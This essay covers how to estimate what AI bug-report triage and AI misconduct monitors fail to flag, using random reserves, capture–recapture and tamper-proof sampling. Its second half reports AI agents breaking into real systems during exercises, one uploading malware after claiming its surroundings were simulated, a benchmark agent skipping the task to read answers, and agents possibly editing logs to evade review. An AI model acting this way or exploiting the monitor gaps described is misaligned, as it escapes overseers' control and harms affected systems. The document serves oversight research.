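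HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform, lets AI agents close clear-cut spam, duplicates and reports that don't describe a real problem. Lee (2026) says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the agents close nearly half of all reports and match or beat human analysts on these simpler cases. If a researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it. Like other appeals, these reviews don't show how many closures are wrong.

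The software company Elastic runs its own AI triage after HackerOne's, so its system never receives the reports that HackerOne's AI filters out. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the system rejects about 70% of the remaining reports without trying to reproduce them, and its decisions matched past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports. A person still makes the final decision, but can read the system's analysis first and may copy its mistakes.

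A system can agree with people 85% of the time and still have a high miss rate. If people had accepted 15% of those reports, a system that rejected everything would also have reached 85% agreement. On a smaller sample, Elastic reports 84% agreement and 68% precision, meaning that people had accepted 68% of the reports the system would have accepted. With those figures, the miss rate would be 12% if 30% of the sample was valid, but 62% if only 20% was. Elastic doesn't publish the miss rate, though it found that the system was too strict with reports of cross-site scripting, a common type of web flaw.

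Elastic's system also requires more evidence for types of flaw that people have rarely accepted. It therefore repeats any mistakes in people's past decisions, and Elastic's plan to feed new decisions back into the system could make those mistakes permanent.

Microsoft's tests of its own bug-finding agents have a similar gap. Microsoft (2026) reports that the agents found all 21 flaws planted in a test program and 96% of the flaws the company had confirmed over five years in one Windows component. Neither test includes flaws that people reported but Microsoft wrongly closed.

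### Closed reports that proved real

Facebook discovered one well-known wrong rejection because the reporter persisted. In 2013, Khalil Shreateh told Facebook that he could post on the pages of people who weren't his friends. The security team replied that this wasn't a bug. Shreateh then used the flaw to post on Mark Zuckerberg's page, and Facebook fixed it.

Limits on submissions can stop a report even earlier. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes a startup, Bynario, that found a serious flaw in Apple's operating system but couldn't report it because Apple had capped its submissions. A sample of closed reports would not include this flaw. Apple could find out what it misses because of the cap by accepting a small random share of submissions over the limit.

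No bug-bounty program appears to have published results from re-examining a random sample of its closed reports. The nearest equivalent is curl's public system. Since October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, and it labels each report with its decision. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) invites anyone to challenge these labels, including decisions that a report isn't a vulnerability. Volunteers will probably look at the interesting cases, so their objections can't be used to measure how often curl is wrong.

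HackerOne could easily start re-checking a uniform random sample of the reports its agents close. Singh and Prins (2026) say in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* that the company logs its agents' decisions and reasoning, so it has a list of closed reports to draw from.

### A reserve for closed reports

Suppose a program closes 5,000 reports a quarter and reserves 300 slots.

| Part of the reserve | Slots | How to fill them |
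|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 200 | Draw at random from all closures, including spam and duplicates |
| Stratified | 70 | Draw extra reports by attack type, reporter history and reason for closure |
| Unfamiliar | 30 | Pick findings that fit no existing category |

If none of the 200 uniformly sampled reports is real, elusion is probably below 1.5%, but the closed reports could still include about 74 real flaws. The program should estimate elusion from the uniform sample alone, unless it weights the stratified reports by their propensities.

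An AI lab might add stratified slots for biology, where FAR.AI's judge missed the most, and Elastic might add them for cross-site scripting. Newcomers also need some slots. HackerOne uses a researcher's record to help route reports, and a newcomer whose good reports are wrongly closed can't build a record.

Six attack types, three levels of experience and four reasons for closure make 72 combinations, which leaves about one exploration slot for each. The program should instead set separate minimums for each attack type, level of experience and reason for closure, so that one report can count toward three minimums.

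Unfamiliar findings need their own exploration slots because a sorting agent will put them in the closest existing category or mark them irrelevant. A person can fill these slots by skimming short summaries of reports that the agent found hard to classify. The chosen reports can reveal a missing category.

### Reproducing the flaw

The best way to judge a report is to try to reproduce the flaw on the version the researcher used. If an update has since fixed the flaw, reviewers who test a newer version may wrongly conclude that it never existed.

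An AI model may answer differently each time, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack works 30% of the time, three attempts will all fail about 34% of the time, while ten will all fail about 3% of the time. The laboratory should decide in advance how many attempts to make and how many must succeed.

Reports marked as duplicates need a different test. Reviewers can apply the fix for the original report and then retry the attack described in the supposed duplicate. If the attack still works, the two reports probably describe different flaws, or the fix is incomplete.

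Reproducing a finding shows that the reported behavior happens, but people still have to decide whether it matters, and their standard can shift under pressure. Stenberg writes on his blog that curl now has higher requirements for calling something a vulnerability. If curl re-examined old closed reports by its new standard, it might find fewer mistakes simply because the definition had changed.

Elastic's figures give a rough estimate of the time and money required. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so 300 slots would take 150 to 300 hours a quarter. AI analysis and reproduction would add about $400 to $1,800. The program could save time by having agents attempt every reproduction and having engineers examine only the successes and unclear results. The program should include some known flaws to measure how many the agents fail to reproduce.

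### Secrecy and live flaws

A wrongly closed report may describe a flaw that attackers can still use, so the reserve's reviewers need the same security as the original team. FAR.AI published its overall results but limits the full version to governments, AI developers, safety institutes and established researchers. A program can likewise publish its elusion and miss rates without publishing the reports.

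Some maintainers think secrecy matters less now. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that attackers can find the same flaws by running the same AI models. This argument is a reasonable case for letting outsiders check minor software reports, but it is much weaker for a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because the response itself is dangerous. Public review also makes wrongly rejecting a report riskier, since anyone can read about a flaw the maintainers have decided not to treat as a vulnerability. Curl still handles high-severity and critical reports privately.

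The program should draw reports for the reserve every day, because a live flaw could wait three months if the draw happened only at the end of the quarter. It can do this by giving each report a fixed chance of selection when the report closes. If reviewers confirm a flaw, they should send it for repair at once and record the verdict for later use in the estimate.

Finding more flaws helps less if nobody has time to fix them. Risky Bulletin reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had confirmed more than 1,500 critical bugs, of which almost 100 had patches. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of December 5, 2026, that curl postponed work on 25 new low-severity findings from Anthropic until after its next release. A team in this position could limit its targeted slots to flaws that would be serious if real, while keeping the uniform draw small but unrestricted.

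## Checking what AI monitors leave unflagged

AI agents write code, run experiments and operate other software, and each run leaves a transcript of the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. Companies produce far more transcripts than people can read, so an automated monitor scores them for signs of misconduct, and people read the highest-scoring ones. In this oversight queue, a wrong rejection is a transcript that contains misconduct but isn't flagged.

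Reading a few unflagged transcripts does little harm, but serious misconduct is rare and the transcripts can run to hundreds of millions.

### How Anthropic's queue works

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that did much of their coding. The company used two monitors, both built on an older Claude model. One received only the agent's output, including its reasoning, while the other also received the prompt the agent was responding to.

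| Traffic | Share the first monitor read | Share the second monitor read |
|---|---|---|
| Most common agent software | All output with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the agent acted |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of output with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | – | A further 0.02% |
| Anything the first monitor flagged | – | All |

If each prompt contains the whole run so far, the 25% sample shows the second monitor more than 25% of the actions. A bad action followed by nine more exchanges has a 94% chance of appearing in something the second monitor reads, while one in the final exchange has only a 25% chance.

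Each monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. A second stage removed common false alarms, discarding 95% of the second monitor's flags, and summarized the rest. Researchers read about 50 runs a week. They therefore did not read the unflagged transcripts or most of the flagged ones.

Anthropic tested the second stage by planting five transcripts of staged misconduct in a day's traffic. Four reached the researchers, which is consistent with a true rate from 28% to 99%. The company didn't run a similar test on flags from the first monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many real cases each change would lose. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both, but the second stage dropped them, probably because it focused on more dangerous behavior.

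### What people read besides the flags

Anthropic reports that researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated behavioral tests. They picked a "substantial minority" of these at random, by searching for particular text, or by other methods that ignored the monitor's scores, and they found few important misses.

This is close to a reserve, but Anthropic gives no counts, and the random picks are mixed with the searches, so nobody can calculate elusion from it. If the researchers spent 30 hours at ten minutes a transcript and chose a third at random, they would have read 60 random transcripts. Even if all 60 were clean, elusion could be as high as 5%. In its account of the queue for staff use, Anthropic doesn't mention anyone reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

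Evaluations, the tests a company runs on its models, had less coverage. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests had run. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises that should have had no internet access.

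Anthropic explained in September that that search had missed a fourth incident. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs that it thought could have reached the internet, but it had used an AI agent to find those transcripts, and the agent missed a set. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering files for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The set contained a break-in from January.

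Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. This scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A uniform sample of 3,000 transcripts would almost certainly have missed these incidents. They involved seven runs, so if each run is one transcript, a sample of that size from the 481 million would include one of them about once in 23,000 attempts. But a sample could test the first pass, because 472 million transcripts got no closer look after it.

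The fourth incident also shows why the draw needs a complete list. The incident wasn't among the 141,000 transcripts, so no random sample of them could have included it. Monitors can have similar gaps. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a classifier for chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap, which the company hadn't noticed at the time. An overseer should draw from everything the agents did, including traffic that no monitor scored.

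### What METR made of the evidence

METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards.

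They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so their review criticizes the strength of Anthropic's argument and doesn't estimate elusion. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, although METR states that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. A separate agreement gave METR access to transcripts and staff to investigate the break-ins. That kind of access would let an outside group draw and read its own sample of transcripts.

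### A test of transcript scanners

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) measured how much automated scanners miss. The scanners looked for flaws in tests for agents, not for misconduct, but the measurement problem is the same. In one transcript, the task was to run three scripts and report the labels on the final graph. The agent found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the scripts, and a scanner flagged this as a leaked answer.

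The researchers wanted to estimate each scanner's sensitivity, the share of real flaws it finds. They calculated that they would need about 100 confirmed flaws for a usable estimate. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, that means reading about 1,000 transcripts. To save work, they aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and used inverse propensity weighting to correct for the uneven sampling. They still struggled to reach 100 confirmed flaws.

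| Flaw | Transcripts people checked | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within the agent's reach | 333 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) | 75% (63–88%) |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) | 61% (40–89%) |
| Answer easy to guess | 79 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) | 93% (79–100%) |
| Broken tools | 167 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) | 78% (45–100%) |

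The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. They are wide partly because each miss found in the sample of unflagged transcripts counts as several in the estimate. Suppose people confirm 10 flaws among the flagged transcripts and read 25 of the 225 unflagged ones. The estimated sensitivity is 100% if they find no misses, but 53% if they find one, because that miss counts as nine.

GPT-5.4 was much better at finding guessable answers than unclear formats, so a monitor's overall sensitivity can hide a serious weakness. The two scanners together caught more flaws but also wrongly flagged 13% to 20% of sound transcripts, which would mean at least 130,000 false alarms per million.

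These sensitivities may be too high. The people checking the transcripts could see the scanners' output, which may have swayed them. Mohl and colleagues warn that the checkers may also have missed flaws. Some of the flaws the scanners found would have been difficult or impossible for a person to spot unaided.

### Why 3,000 clean transcripts prove little

Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts. The monitor flags 1,000, and people confirm misconduct in 100 of those. The overseer then reads a uniform sample of 3,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing wrong.

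By the zero-event formula, elusion is probably below 0.1%. However, 0.1% of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts is about 1,000, so the monitor may have caught 100 bad transcripts and missed 1,000, a miss rate of 91%.

| Unflagged transcripts read, all clean | Bad ones that may remain | Highest plausible miss rate | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 1,000 | 91% | 500 hours |
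| 29,500 | 100 | 50% | 4,900 hours |
| 258,600 | 10 | 9% | 43,100 hours |

At Anthropic's pace of 50 runs a week, even the first row would take 60 weeks, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. Reading more runs chosen uniformly at random is therefore a poor way to narrow the range. The overseer can do better by deciding which misses matter most and by using a second detector.

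### Reading more where agents have more access

An agent that can change production systems or training data can do more damage than one that answers questions about a spreadsheet. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts come from agents with that access. A uniform sample of 3,000 would include only about 60 of them. Even if all 60 were clean, about 970 of the 20,000 could still be bad.

If the overseer instead reads 2,000 of these transcripts and 1,000 of the others, a clean result limits the number of bad transcripts in the high-access group to 28. The limit for the rest rises from about 1,000 to about 2,900. This is a good trade if misconduct by a high-access agent is far more harmful. (Each limit has 95% confidence separately, so the confidence that both hold is only about 90%.)

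The overseer should define the groups by the permissions an agent had, which the company can look up, rather than by what the agent appeared to be doing. Someone would have to interpret the transcript to decide what the agent was doing, and they could make the same mistake as the monitor.

### Using a second detector

A second detector can find some of the transcripts the first one missed, and the overlap between their findings helps estimate how many both missed, as it did for the two people who checked the food-ordering chatbot. Biologists call this method capture–recapture. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a new catch has marks.

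Suppose the first detector finds 40 bad transcripts and the second finds 30, with 20 in common, and people have confirmed all of them. The second detector found half of the first one's 40, so its 30 finds imply a total of 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two detectors found 50 different transcripts between them, so about 10 remain undetected. With counts this small, the total could reasonably be from 50 to 70, even if the method's assumptions hold.

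The main assumption is that the detectors' successes are unrelated. In practice, some misconduct is easy for both detectors to catch and some is hard for both. Suppose the true number of bad transcripts is 100, of which 40 are easy to detect and 60 are hard.

| | Easy (40) | Hard (60) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector finds | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Second detector finds | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Both find, on average | 19.2 | 0.8 | 20 |

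The counts are the same as before, so the formula again gives 60, but the true number of remaining transcripts is 50 instead of 10. Most of the overlap comes from the easy cases, which makes the second detector look better than it is. If neither detector can recognize a kind of misconduct, the estimate leaves out every case of it.

The scanner results give a rough idea of the size of this error. For answers within the agent's reach, GPT-5.4 found 70% of the flaws and Sonnet found 42%. Together they found 75%, so both found the same 37%. Capture–recapture would have estimated the total at about 80% of the number of flaws that people confirmed. For unclear formats, the scanners overlapped less than chance would predict, so the same formula would have overstated the total. Both comparisons are uncertain because the intervals are wide.

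Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning and found that they would have missed the worst break-in among its incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Another monitor that read the same reasoning might well have made the same mistake.

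A better second detector would use different evidence. Anthropic found that separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when they were given each tool's output without the earlier transcript. A detector could work this way, or it could check network records, rather than the transcript, for connections that shouldn't exist. Anthropic's live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught this type of behavior.

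The two detectors also have to read the same transcripts separately. In Anthropic's April queue, the second monitor automatically read everything the first had flagged, which would inflate the overlap. An overseer could still use capture–recapture on such a queue by counting only the transcripts that the second monitor would have read anyway as part of its sample.

### Readers' attention and users' privacy

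Readers tire during long runs of harmless transcripts, so the overseer should plant some known bad ones in the sample to measure how many readers miss. If readers recognize 30 of 40 planted ones, the estimate of how many bad transcripts might remain after a clean sample of 3,000 rises from 1,000 to about 1,300.

Reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. A few exploration slots could go to dismissed flags, since the process turned these items away too.

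Many transcripts are too long for anyone to read. Each run in the break-ins lasted 10 to 34 hours, and Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use 100 million tokens or more on a single task, which would take a person roughly 5,000 hours to read. Readers will usually depend on an AI summary, which may leave out the same thing the monitor overlooked. For part of the sample, the overseer should give readers randomly chosen stretches of the original transcript and count each stretch as the sampled item.

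Privacy is a bigger problem for random samples than for flagged transcripts, because a flag gives the company a reason to look. A random draw mostly exposes people who did nothing wrong, and their transcripts may contain medical questions or trade secrets. Even if the company reads only 3,000 of 999,000 transcripts, a user with 500 of them has a 78% chance that someone will read at least one.

The company should tell users about the sampling, remove names before anyone reads the text, and limit who can see it. Readers can often start with the agent's actions and open the user's messages only if an action looks wrong. A business customer could also do the sampling on its own premises and report only the counts.

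Each protection can hide some misconduct. Automatic redaction may remove the evidence, and an agent that deceives a user may look harmless if the reader sees only its actions. If the company promises some customers that nobody will read their transcripts, it should leave those transcripts out of the 999,000 and make no claim about them. User complaints are another source of information about external use, but like other appeals, they catch only what users notice. Anthropic lists negative ratings, emails and social media posts among the ways it learns of strange behavior.

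### Making the draw outside the monitored system

A random sample is useful only if the agents can't affect what goes into it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), METR's David Rein argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display transcripts as security-critical. Current models are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. But if an agent can edit or delete its logs, a sample of 3,000 clean transcripts may contain only what the agent left in them.

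The company can reduce this risk by copying each transcript, as the agent works, to a separate store that the agent doesn't have permission to change. A separate system should pick the sample after the run ends, using random numbers the agent can't see or predict. If the agent knew in advance which runs people would read, it could behave well only in those.

Someone should also compare the number of stored transcripts with an independent record, such as the computing provider's count of model calls. This would reveal missing transcripts as well as gaps like the one in Anthropic's first search. The people who make the draw shouldn't report to the team that runs the agents, because that team has a reason to want a clean result.

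Rein also recommends treating the transcripts as untrusted. A model that summarizes them for readers might follow instructions hidden in the text, or accept an agent's false account of what it did. Readers can check important statements against records that the agent didn't write.

### What an overseer can claim

After a clean sample of 3,000, the overseer in the example could publish a statement like this:

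> Between January and March, our agents produced 999,000 transcripts that our monitor did not flag. We drew 3,000 uniformly at random from a complete copy that the agents could not alter. Readers found no misconduct, as we had defined it, in this sample. The same readers recognized 75% of planted cases. If real cases are as easy to recognize as planted ones, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1,330 of the unflagged transcripts contained misconduct.

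The number of possible misses is more informative than a rate of 0.13%, because outsiders can compare it with the 100 confirmed cases. The overseer couldn't claim that the monitor catches most misconduct, since the sample is consistent with a miss rate of 93%. The statement also doesn't cover a new model, or the same model after it gets new tools or permissions.
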